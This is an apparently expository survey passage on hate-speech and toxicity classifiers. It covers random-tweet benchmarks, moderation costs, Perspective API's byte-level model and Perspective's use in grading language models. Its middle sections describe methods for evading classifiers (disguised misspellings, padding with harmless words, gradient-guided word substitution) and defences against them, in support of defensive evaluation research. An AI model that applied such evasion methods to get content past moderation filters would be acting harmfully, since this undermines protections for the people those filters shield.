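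The researchers fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa pre-trained on tweets, on different datasets and tested it on the same random sample of Nigerian tweets. Trained on HateXplain, a collection of American English posts, it scored 84.2% on held-out HateXplain posts but 0.6% on the Nigerian sample. Trained on the researchers' own Nigerian tweets, it scored 22.5% on that sample. The prevalence of hate speech was the same in both tests, so the 22-point gap must come from the training data. The classifier trained on HateXplain did worse partly because it gave very high scores to a common Hausa greeting, which contains a string of letters that is an antisemitic slur in the United States.

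Pre-training also mattered. After fine-tuning on the Nigerian tweets, BERTweet scored 34.0% on the random sample and HateBERT scored 7.6%. HateBERT had extra pre-training on posts from banned Reddit communities. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues suggest that it did badly because those posts are mostly American, come from another website, and contain a lot of offensive language that is not hate speech. The two models were closer on the held-out tweets, at 83.6% and 67.8%.

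The researchers had chosen part of their Nigerian training data by searching for insults and words for often-targeted groups, but this search would have missed 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample, which contained none of the listed words. To find more varied examples, they trained a classifier on the keyword-selected tweets, used it to score millions of others, labelled 100 from the highest-scoring tenth, and retrained it, repeating this 25 times. Of the hateful tweets they found this way, 73% contained none of the listed words. Training on tweets selected this way gave higher average precision on the random sample than training on the same number of keyword-selected tweets with the same share of hateful ones.

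### Offensive posts, quoted hate and political targets

In HateDay, offensive tweets that were not hateful made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Offensive and hateful tweets share many swear words, and offensive ones are from 2.5 times (French) to 19 times (Portuguese) as common.

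Tonneau and colleagues also read the neutral tweets that received high scores. Many mentioned hate speech without expressing it, such as one that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". HateCheck tests for this error with quoted hate, and the error also occurs in ordinary tweets. Other tweets were only a few letters away from being hateful. A substantial share were replies that might have been hateful, but annotators could not tell without seeing the conversation. A larger language model would also need the earlier messages to resolve these cases.

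The hateful tweets the classifiers missed were often about politics. Among hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores, political targets were overrepresented in ten of the twelve samples, while religious targets were underrepresented in ten. Researchers have built many datasets about religion and race but few about politics, although political groups were the targets of 66% of the hate speech in the German sample, the highest share in any sample.

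Some of the measured failure is concept shift, as in transfer between academic datasets, because definitions of hate speech differ. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many definitions cover only groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or sex. A classifier trained on one of those definitions may rank the tweet low because similar posts were labelled harmless in its training data.

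To measure the effect of neglected targets, Tonneau and colleagues compared the share of academic datasets that cover each type of target with the share of hateful HateDay tweets aimed at it, for each language or country. The more similar the two sets of shares were, the higher the best classifier's average precision tended to be (correlation 0.76). The number of labelled academic posts did not correlate significantly with performance (−0.47, p = 0.127). English had 590,142 such posts and a best score of 10.1%, while French had 18,071 and 37.7%.

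With only twelve data points, these correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the English and American points are not independent because they use the same academic datasets. The prevalence of hate speech may also contribute to the correlations. India had the highest prevalence and the highest average precision, 42.9%, and some of that score would come from hate speech being more common there. The results support labelling more posts about neglected targets, but they don't show how much this would improve a classifier.

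### How much people would have to read

Since no classifier combined high precision with high recall, Tonneau and colleagues considered having people check every tweet that a classifier flags. The share of all tweets they would have to read is

$$S = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{precision}}$$

If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and reviewers want to find 80% of them at a precision of 5.6%, they have to read 10% of all tweets. In HateDay, catching more than 80% of hate speech similarly required people to read at least 10% of the day's tweets. Reading 10% caught between 70% and 90% of hate speech in most samples but only 40% in the Turkish sample. Reading 1% caught between 20% and 40% in most samples.

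Ten per cent was 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, reading each English tweet once would take about 6,400 moderators working every day.

The same figures allow a fairer comparison with the academic datasets. If reading 1% of tweets finds 30% of the hateful ones and reading 10% finds 80%, the false-positive rates are about 0.8% and 9.5%. If 30% of tweets were hateful, a classifier with those rates would have an average precision of roughly 80%. The best classifiers for each language averaged only about 45% on the academic datasets. The comparison is rough, because the share of hateful posts in the academic data may differ between languages, but it suggests that the classifiers separated hateful from harmless posts better in the random sample, probably because most random tweets contain nothing that resembles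 hate speech. Their low scores on HateDay therefore come largely from the rarity of hateful tweets, though the false alarms still create just as much work for moderators.

Moderators can save effort by prioritizing the tweets that will be seen most. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated human review of tweets ranked by a combination of their hate score and their likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no such engagement, while the most popular 11% received 80% of it. With three people reading each tweet, preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. For English alone, the figures are 1.3% and 8.2%.

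With the number of moderators the company reported in 2023, the same method would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement in the six languages with staffing figures. All these estimates are probably optimistic because the simulation used the same ten minutes of engagement both to choose the tweets and to measure the benefit, whereas a real moderator can prevent only later engagement, which is harder to predict. They also assume that reviewers make no mistakes. However, using one reader per tweet would cut the cost to a third.

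### Larger samples and newer models

HateDay covers one platform on one day, and some of its samples contain very few hateful tweets, with only 31 for Kenya. Tonneau and colleagues could test only public models. Platforms have private ones and can use user reports, account history and the rest of a conversation. The two prompted models had 8 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024.

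Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues addressed some of these limits in 2026. They used 30,000 random tweets per language from the same day and applied Twitter's policy, which protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. The prevalence of hate speech across the eight languages fell to 0.29%. Perspective was the best classifier in every language, and its average precision ranged from 2% for Turkish to 31% for French, with 11% for English. Its mean over the eight languages was 15%, compared with 18% for the best classifiers on HateDay. A classifier that ranked tweets equally well under both definitions would probably have lost more than 3 points, because hate speech was less than half as common under the new one. The classifiers may therefore be somewhat better at finding hate against protected groups than hate against political ones.

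The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and gave it a definition of hate speech with examples of what to include. It achieved high recall only at very low precision. At this prevalence, even a low false-alarm rate makes precision low. A model that caught 95% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would have a precision of 12%. GPT-5.1 gave a yes-or-no answer for each tweet, so the researchers could not reduce its false alarms by raising a threshold, as they could with Perspective. Newer models might have fewer false alarms, but their false-alarm rate would need to be well below 1% for automatic removal to be acceptable.

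A system in actual use can also err by missing harmful posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines the labels that the social network Bluesky applies to posts for nine kinds of harm, including threats, intolerance, self-harm and pornography. Annotators agreed with the labels on 83.7% of a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, but in 1,000 random posts, Bluesky had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful ones. Someone who checked only the labelled posts would have concluded that the system worked well. A random thousand probably contains few harmful posts, so the 22.2% figure is imprecise, and the mix of harms makes both figures hard to compare with HateDay.

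Measuring recall this way is expensive because most of the random posts that annotators read are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a cheaper way to estimate prevalence every day. The method uses a classifier's scores to set each post's chance of selection, so that likely violations are sampled more often, and a language model labels the selected posts. To keep the estimate representative, the method weights each selected post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 posts.

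The labels still have to be very accurate. If the true prevalence is 0.7% and the language model wrongly marks 1% of harmless posts as violations, the uncorrected estimate would be about 1.7%, more than twice the true figure.

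## Misspelled and disguised insults: classifiers tested on altered text

People who weren't thinking about classifiers probably wrote most of the tweets in HateDay. Someone who expects a classifier to screen a comment can alter it so that the classifier misses it but people still understand it. They can change characters to misspell or disguise a word, add harmless text around an unchanged insult, or replace whole words with others of similar meaning.

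To test a classifier on misspelled or disguised insults, researchers usually use software to alter comments that already have labels, whereas the annotators on Dynabench wrote new posts. Altering comments automatically is much cheaper than having people write new ones, but researchers have to assume that each altered comment still deserves its original label.

### What happens to a misspelled "idiot"

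The misspelling in "You are an idoit" barely slows a human reader, but it can keep a BERT classifier from using most of what it learned about the word "idiot". BERT's vocabulary has a single piece for "idiot", and fine-tuning teaches the classifier to treat that piece as strong evidence of toxicity. Because "idoit" is not in the vocabulary, WordPiece might split it into "id" and "##oit", which have little to do with insults.

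The other words help only a little, because "You are an ___" fits "artist" as well as "idiot".

Subwords still handle misspellings better than whole words do. *HABERTOR* (2020) describes the handling of deliberately misspelled abuse as one of WordPiece's advantages. WordPiece keeps fragments of the misspelled word, whereas a whole-word vocabulary would leave only an "unknown" marker. If the writer only repeats the last letter of "idiot", the first fragment may be "idiot" itself. The effect of a misspelling therefore depends on where it falls in the word.

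### Typos and added words before BERT

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested seven classifiers that predate BERT. They altered only the hateful or abusive test comments, either by adding a typo to the longer words or by adding 10 to 50 common words at the end. The table gives F1 on the hateful or abusive class for four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Data | Unaltered | Typos | Added words |
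|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on character strings | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Small neural network on character strings | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network on words | Waseem and Hovy tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| LSTM on words | Waseem and Hovy tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Typos did less damage to the classifiers that used character strings, as expected, since a swapped letter leaves most of the short strings in a word unchanged. But these classifiers also had different data. The Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets 20, so a Wikipedia comment had more chances to contain a second insult that the typos left readable. The table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

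Unlike misspellings, added harmless words leave the insult intact but outweigh it. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word and gives a comment a raw score of 2.0, which corresponds to a toxicity probability of 0.88. Adding 30 harmless words with a weight of −0.1 each lowers the raw score to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that people don't judge comments this way, because an insult makes a comment rude even if the rest of it is polite.

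Gröndahl and colleagues also tested Jigsaw's Perspective by changing word boundaries and adding one friendly word to nine insulting sentences. Each had originally scored at least 0.88, and all nine fell below 0.40. Older tricks had partly stopped working by then. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had altered a sentence containing "you're an idiot" by hand and lowered its score to 0.20. When Gröndahl and colleagues retested the same altered sentence on an updated Perspective, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the unaltered version.

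### Character noise and BERT

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, ran a similar test on BERT. They listed 50,000 words associated with toxic comments. In one version of the test set, they altered every listed word by reordering letters, using look-alike symbols or substituting a similarly spelled word. In another version, they left those words alone and repeated some of the comment's harmless words at the end. They made the changes without querying the classifier. The table gives BERT's recall on toxic comments.

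| Test comments | Jigsaw 2018 | OffensEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Harmless words added | 0.882 | 0.650 |
| Characters changed | 0.608 | 0.313 |

Character changes cut recall by a third on the Wikipedia comments and by more than half on the tweets. Added words cut it by only 4% on the comments and 10% on the tweets. Added words may affect BERT less than they affected the 2018 classifiers because attention can give an insult a large weight however many other words surround it. But the two studies added different text, so their results aren't directly comparable.

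Kurita and colleagues also tested a recurrent network that started from fastText word vectors, which are built from short character strings. On unaltered OffensEval tweets, BERT's ROC AUC was 0.889 and the recurrent network's was 0.850. With both kinds of change applied, BERT fell to 0.734 and the recurrent network to 0.755. BERT no longer led, though the test has only 240 offensive tweets, so the recurrent network's higher score could be chance. BERT still scored well above logistic regression on whole words, which fell from 0.813 to 0.639.

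The character changes were heavier than most people would make. The list of 50,000 words must have included many ordinary ones, because English doesn't have that many insults, and the published examples contain misspellings of "whose", "needs" and "nothing". Someone trying to evade a filter would probably disguise one or two words and leave the rest of the sentence readable.

### Whether altered comments keep their meaning

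An altered comment is a fair test only if it is still insulting, because otherwise the classifier may be right to let it through. Kurita and colleagues asked ten native speakers to rate the toxicity of 200 comments, half of them toxic, in either the original or the altered version. The original got the higher rating 14% of the time, and the overall difference was not significant at the 1% level. With two ratings per version, the comparison could easily have missed a small loss of toxicity.

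Some automatic changes clearly alter the meaning. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that a widely used tool for simulating typos turned "garbage" into "garage" and "dumb" into "dub". They also checked whether people use the spellings such tools produce. Of 244 spellings this tool generated for five swear words, 52% had each been used by at least 50 people on Reddit. When the tool altered a longer list of offensive words, only 7% of the resulting spellings appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. For two other tools, which rely on accented or look-alike letters, the shares were between 0% and 3%.

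Le and colleagues therefore collected their altered spellings from real text. They searched 18 million sentences for words that sound alike and differ by few letters, and found over 600,000 variants. People who compared comments altered with these spellings to comments altered by the typo tool tended to find the real spellings closer to the original meaning and more like human writing. The comparison ranks the two methods but doesn't measure how often either one preserves the meaning.

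For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) took misspellings written by real users, inserted them into toxic Jigsaw comments, and had people verify the altered comments. The first version (2023) gives scores at a threshold of 0.5, which are recall because all the comments were toxic. On the unaltered comments, a RoBERTa classifier scored highest at 0.915, while Perspective scored 0.814. On the altered comments, Perspective scored highest at 0.672, followed by BERT at 0.557. RoBERTa scored below both, so its recall fell by more than 35 points, compared with 14 for Perspective.

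This test is better evidence than the earlier ones that ordinary misspellings seriously harm the performance of fine-tuned encoders. It may somewhat exaggerate BERT's weakness, because a BERT model selected which words to alter. Perspective's smaller loss is consistent with its design, which processes text as characters instead of word pieces.

### Random misspellings and a deliberate search

The drop in detection also depends on how the attacker chooses the misspellings. Le and colleagues gave Perspective 200 toxic comments. It detected 95% of them unaltered and 82% when real misspellings replaced up to half of the words at random. (They call this measure precision, but because all the comments were toxic, it is the share detected.) They then used a program that tried different spellings, which could include simulated typos, and kept those that lowered the classifier's score most. Perspective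 detected only 12% of the resulting comments.

A test on spam also suggests that a few fixed edits do little to help messages evade a classifier. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) altered some spam messages with a fixed sequence of edits that changed characters, inserted spaces and added a polite closing phrase. Their DistilBERT filter still classified every altered message they show as spam.

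An automatic search measures what a determined attacker might achieve, while random changes are closer to what a typical user does. A user who sees only whether a comment was published can still try several spellings, but much more slowly than a program that reads the classifier's score after each attempt.

### Word substitution in 2025

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested word substitution on both BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 Jigsaw comments and, separately, on 50,000 ToxiGen statements. Their attack had full access to the classifier's weights and used gradients to find the changes most likely to raise the loss, then chose real words close to those changes. In one comment about "imbeciles", it replaced "observations" with "terms" and left the insult unchanged, and the classifier no longer flagged the comment.

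| Classifier | Accuracy on a balanced test set | Share of 7,400 texts attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 60.8% |

On Jigsaw comments in their natural mix of toxic and non-toxic, BERT's accuracy was 94.9% and RoBERTa's was 94.5%. Both were less than 3 points above the accuracy of a program that flags nothing. RoBERTa held up better against the word-replacement attack, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga note that a BERT model suggested the replacements, which may have made the attack weaker against RoBERTa.

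Every classifier's reported accuracy fell to nearly zero under attack, but that figure covers only the texts on which the attack succeeded, so it has to be close to zero. If an attack counts as successful only when the classifier was right beforehand, RoBERTa would still have classified about 62% of all the attacked Jigsaw comments correctly, and BERT about 27%.

A larger problem is that most of the successful Jigsaw attacks made the classifiers flag harmless comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, but the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of those successes (88%) involved harmless comments. For RoBERTa, the share was at least 76%. These errors show that the classifiers are fragile, but people trying to evade moderation have no reason to cause them.

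### A defence that also hides abuse

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared three defences. The first switches off the two attention heads that contributed most to the errors on attacked texts. Each layer has 12 heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. The second trains the classifier on word vectors shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The third adds attacked texts to the training data, one for every three ordinary ones. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered texts, then on successfully attacked ones.

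| Classifier | No defence | Two heads off | Training on shifted vectors | Training on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

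The best defence on Jigsaw was switching off heads, while the best on ToxiGen was training on attacked texts, which did not lower accuracy on unaltered texts there. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this difference to a single head doing much of the classification on Jigsaw. Switching off that head lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the balanced test set by 11.6 points, whereas switching off any single head lowered the ToxiGen classifiers' accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

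Switching off heads looks almost free on Jigsaw only because so few of the comments are toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured its cost to RoBERTa on other mixes of unaltered comments. Accuracy fell by 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. If $a$ is the loss of accuracy on toxic comments and $b$ the loss on harmless ones, then

$$0.1a + 0.9b = 1.67 \qquad 0.9a + 0.1b = 36.88$$

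which gives $a \approx 41$ and $b \approx -3$. The defended classifier misses 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flags 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. It does well on the attacked Jigsaw comments largely because most of them are harmless and it flags less. A program that flagged nothing would do better still, classifying at least 88% of BERT's attacked comments correctly.

The ToxiGen result for RoBERTa is more informative, since toxic texts made up about 45% of the successful attacks. But even this test is easy for the defended classifiers, because it uses texts chosen to fool the undefended ones. Changing the classifier in almost any way should correct some of those errors. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga gave the same texts to Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety classifier, at most 15% of the attacks succeeded. New attacks designed against the defended classifiers would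 be a harder test.

### Correcting the spelling first

The easiest defence against character changes is to undo them before the text reaches the classifier. Le and colleagues tried three steps in sequence: removing accents, replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and running a neural spell-checker. The table gives the share of toxic comments that a search program got past each classifier, averaged over three datasets.

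| Source of the altered spellings | BERT | BERT with correction | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented letters | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Look-alike letters | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| Simulated typos | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| Spellings from real text | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |

Correction works when a fixed rule can reverse each disguise. The version of BERT that Le and colleagues used already removes accents, so accented letters barely affected it. RoBERTa had no protection against accented letters until the researchers added the same step. The misspellings people actually write are much harder to correct because they follow no fixed rule. RoBERTa also distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, so unusual capitals gave the attack program more variants to try.

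Spell-checkers work better when no program has searched for misspellings that survive correction. In *NoisyHate*, they restored 58% to 76% of the altered words. In the 2018 tests, a spell-checker raised the LSTM's F1 on comments with typos from 0.40 to 0.67, close to the LSTM's 0.70 on unaltered tweets.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested hand-written correction rules on a Polish BERT-type classifier that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful requests in six ways. Macro-F1 averaged 0.405 without correction and 0.473 with it, compared with 0.496 on unaltered requests. The alterations changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions without correction and 3.0% with it. The researchers call the test a "partly closed loop" because the rules reverse changes the researchers made themselves.

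All 520 requests were harmful, so these results don't show whether spelling correction causes false alarms on ordinary text. A spell-checker might turn an unusual surname or a slang word into an insult. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which usually means a bird but sometimes stands in for a swear word, so whether to correct it depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Training on altered text

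Another option is to train the classifier on altered spellings. When Kurita and colleagues did this with BERT, its recall on similarly altered comments rose from 0.608 to 0.697 on Jigsaw and from 0.313 to 0.529 on OffensEval, still well below the recall on unaltered comments.

Training with both character changes and added words lowered F1 on unaltered comments from 0.685 to 0.653 on Jigsaw and from 0.730 to 0.685 on OffensEval. Recall barely changed, so most of the drop came from extra false alarms. This loss of 3 to 5 points is about as large as the gain from pre-training in many of the held-out comparisons.

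Training on disguised text helps most when the disguise is predictable. In the 2018 tests, replacing letters with digits according to a fixed table reduced the LSTM's F1 from 0.70 to 0.19, and training on the same replacements raised it to 0.71. A classifier can learn such a table, but no training set covers every misspelling. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) trained HateBERT on disguised Korean text and still found error rates between 27% and 36%, depending on the disguise. Changes to spacing and inserted symbols caused the most errors. HateBERT was pre-trained on English text, so a Korean model might do better.

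Le and colleagues trained BERT on real misspellings from news comments, then attacked it with spellings from their main collection, which came from a different source. The training reduced the attack's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%. When the attacker could also use simulated typos, about 70% of attacks still succeeded on two of the three datasets.

### Reading characters instead of word pieces

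Misspellings cause trouble because the tokenizer breaks them into unfamiliar pieces, so one option is to have the model read single characters instead of word pieces. Aguilar, McCann and colleagues (2020) note in *Char2Subword* that such models handle misspellings well but must process very long sequences and have more difficulty learning meaningful words. If a word piece averages four characters, a comment of 50 pieces becomes 200 characters. Attention compares every position with every other, so the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold.

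Aguilar and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps BERT's layers and replaces only its table of vectors. A small added network produces a word's vector from its characters, so "idoit" can get a vector close to that of "idiot".

Reading characters doesn't by itself make a classifier robust to altered text, though. In tests by Kurita and colleagues, ELMo, an older pre-trained model that builds its word vectors from characters, lost 36% of its recall on altered Jigsaw comments, about as much as BERT. They had more success with a character-reading network trained to guess the original word from its altered spelling and the words around it. Character changes reduced this network's recall by 28% on Jigsaw, compared with 33% for BERT. On unaltered OffensEval tweets, however, its F1 was 0.665, while BERT's was 0.730. Averaging the two models' predictions worked better on altered text than using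 either alone, but required running both.

A classifier that handles one kind of misspelling well can still fail on another. Le and colleagues built one that represents each word only by its sound. Attacks that used similar-sounding spellings succeeded at most 15% of the time, but attacks that could also add typos that change the sound succeeded 86% of the time on one dataset and 92% on another.

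### How much altered text there is

Whether any of these defences is worth using depends on how many toxic comments contain disguised words, and researchers know little about this. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a searchable database of over two million spellings, describes altered spellings as frequent on social media. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gives examples of people misspelling hateful words to get past filters. Both show that people disguise words in many ways, but a large collection of spellings could come from a small share of posts.

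Even a rough estimate of the share would be useful. On Jigsaw, training on both kinds of change lowered BERT's recall on unaltered toxic comments from 0.914 to 0.904 and raised its recall on altered ones from 0.604 to 0.765. If $s$ is the share of toxic comments that are altered, the training increases the total number caught when

$$0.161\,s > 0.010\,(1-s)$$

or when $s$ is above about 6%. The true threshold is probably higher, because the training also causes more false alarms and people's own disguises are milder than the ones in the test.

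The share of insults that are disguised can also change once a classifier is in use. Kurita and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the comments in their datasets faced no toxicity filter and so had no reason to disguise anything. Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive tweet before posting it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) compares the drafts with what people then posted, and its categories include tweets in which the writer kept the swear word but disguised its spelling.

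## Perspective API: a deployed classifier applied to text from language models

Jigsaw has run Perspective as a free online service since 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as threat and insult. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems. Jigsaw reported 500 million requests a day in 2021. On random tweets, Perspective performed better than the academic classifiers but still poorly.

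A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic, because Jigsaw scales the scores to a test set in which half of the comments are toxic. Suppose that on a site with that mix, 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds become

$$4 \times \frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx 0.35$$

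or a probability of 26%. A threshold that suits one site may therefore be far too low for another.

### A model that reads bytes

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model that covers many languages. Jigsaw had previously trained separate models for individual languages. The new model's input is bytes, one per English letter, rather than word pieces from a fixed vocabulary.

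At each position in the text, the model looks at blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and turns each block into a vector. It gives each block a score, converts the four scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the weighted vectors:

$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\, X_{b,i}$$

Here $X_{b,i}$ is the vector for the block of size $b$ at position $i$, and $P_{b,i}$ is its weight. The model learns the scoring along with its other parameters, so it can favour useful block sizes. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence. A comment of 200 characters becomes 100 vectors, so attention needs a quarter as many comparisons as it would for single characters.

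Half of the pre-training text came from web pages in many languages. The other half came from 4.6 billion comments and messages that websites had sent to Perspective or that partners had shared, so this half resembled online comments much more than BERT's pre-training text did. The model learned to fill in hidden stretches of text averaging 20 bytes, using an encoder and a decoder (a second network that generates text). Lees and colleagues then removed the decoder, added an output layer, and fine-tuned the model on 38 million records from Perspective's traffic, including translations, with toxicity labels from human annotators.

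The new model has two versions, one with 102 million parameters and one with 268 million. Jigsaw launched the larger one in December 2021 for ten newly supported languages. English and the other existing languages kept their older models at first, so the new model's test results don't describe the classifier that English-language websites were using at the time.

### How the new model handled shifted data

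Lees and colleagues compared the byte-level model with mT5, a multilingual Google model that uses subwords, and with a multilingual BERT that they had pre-trained on Perspective's comments. On held-out production data in twelve languages, the larger byte-level model had an average ROC AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.906 for the larger mT5 and 0.840 for BERT. BERT was still the best on English, at 0.982 compared with 0.977. Reading bytes seems to have helped mainly in languages other than English.

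The next test replaced letters in Civil Comments with look-alikes, such as "@" or "4" for "a". Every model got worse as the share of altered letters rose to 50%, but the smaller byte-level model had the highest ROC AUC whenever any letters were altered. After fine-tuning on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, the byte-level model recovered its score on ordinary comments, while the smaller mT5 remained 2.1 points short. All the replacements came from a fixed list, so they were easier to learn than real misspellings.

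On HatEval, the tweets about women and migrants, the larger byte-level model scored a macro-F1 of 0.551 with no training on that dataset. A RoBERTa pre-trained further on tweets and fine-tuned on HatEval's training data averaged 0.523. Classifiers that weren't trained on a dataset rarely match one that was, although HatEval is difficult even for classifiers trained on it.

The most striking results are on CivilComments-WILDS, which tests classifiers on comments that mention identity groups. The byte-level model and mT5 had extra fine-tuning on Civil Comments but no training to improve performance on the worst-performing group.

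| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy | Reported worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, standard training | 66 million | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| DistilBERT, group DRO | 66 million | 89.9% | 70.0% |
| mT5, small | 148 million | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| Byte-level model, small | 102 million | 94.2% | 82.6% |

The last column probably mixes two measures. Koh and colleagues, who supplied the DistilBERT figures, took the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, with toxic and harmless comments counted separately. Lees and colleagues describe theirs as the lowest accuracy among the eight identities. A program that flagged nothing would score 68% on the second measure, its accuracy on comments that mention Black people, but 0% on the first, because it would misclassify every toxic comment. Much of the rise from 70.0% to 82.6% may therefore come from the change of measure.

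The 2-point gain in average accuracy over the standard DistilBERT does not have this problem. Reading bytes can't explain much of the gain, because mT5 reads subwords and did almost as well. Both mT5 and the byte-level model had already trained on Perspective's 38 million labelled records, which seems a more likely cause, though Lees and colleagues say the exact source of the gain is unclear.

Tests on about two million sentences made from templates also showed signs of the identity shortcut. For certain Korean and Japanese words for gay people, the model was no better than chance at ranking toxic sentences without the word above harmless sentences with it (a ROC AUC of 0.5 or lower).

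### Filtering and grading language models

Jigsaw designed Perspective for conversations between people. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the tool, says developers of language models adopted it to remove toxic text from training data and to measure how much toxic text finished models produced. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that used it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion. Another 83 tested it as a classifier, and 18 were critiques.

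The usual grading method comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and continues it 25 times, and Perspective scores each continuation. One common measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

Taking the worst of 25 continuations magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a language model never writes anything toxic, and Perspective wrongly gives 2% of its continuations a score above 0.5. If the mistakes are independent, the share of prompts that count against the model is

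$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 40\%$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share would be 22%, so a small change in the classifier could make the same language model look almost half as toxic.

Vasserman warned that filtering out too much text can remove ordinary discussion of groups that people often harass online, so that a language model learns to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic words. Grading the model with Perspective may not reveal this damage, because a model that avoids writing about gay people will get few high scores from a classifier that overreacts to the word "gay". Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels and then graded the resulting models with Perspective, so any errors in the labels also affected the grading.

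### Text written by GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier trained on human comments works on machine-written text. They fine-tuned BERT on about 22,000 Civil Comments and ran it on two sets of about 1,000 GPT-3 texts each. For one set, GPT-3 continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. For the other, it wrote controversial or hateful remarks in the voice of people in various jobs, such as a plumber arguing about politics. Three people labelled each text using Perspective's definition of toxicity.

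BERT's F1 was 0.54 on the continued sentences and 0.16 on the invented remarks. Perspective also agreed less with the human labels on the remarks, where Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.15, compared with 0.36 on the continued sentences. Doubtful labels are unlikely to be the cause, because the annotators agreed with one another much more on the remarks.

The remarks tended to be insulting without being crude. In one, a librarian tells someone that their beliefs are "misguided and harmful to society". The annotators called it toxic, but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.11. Zheng and colleagues suggest that grammar could be another misleading cue, since toxic comments on a forum may contain more mistakes than polite ones, while a language model makes few. To show the effect, they had GPT-3 add mistakes to the toxic comments in a training set and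 to the harmless comments in a test set. BERT, trained on this set, classified fewer than one in ten test comments correctly. The link between grammar and toxicity would be much weaker in real comments.

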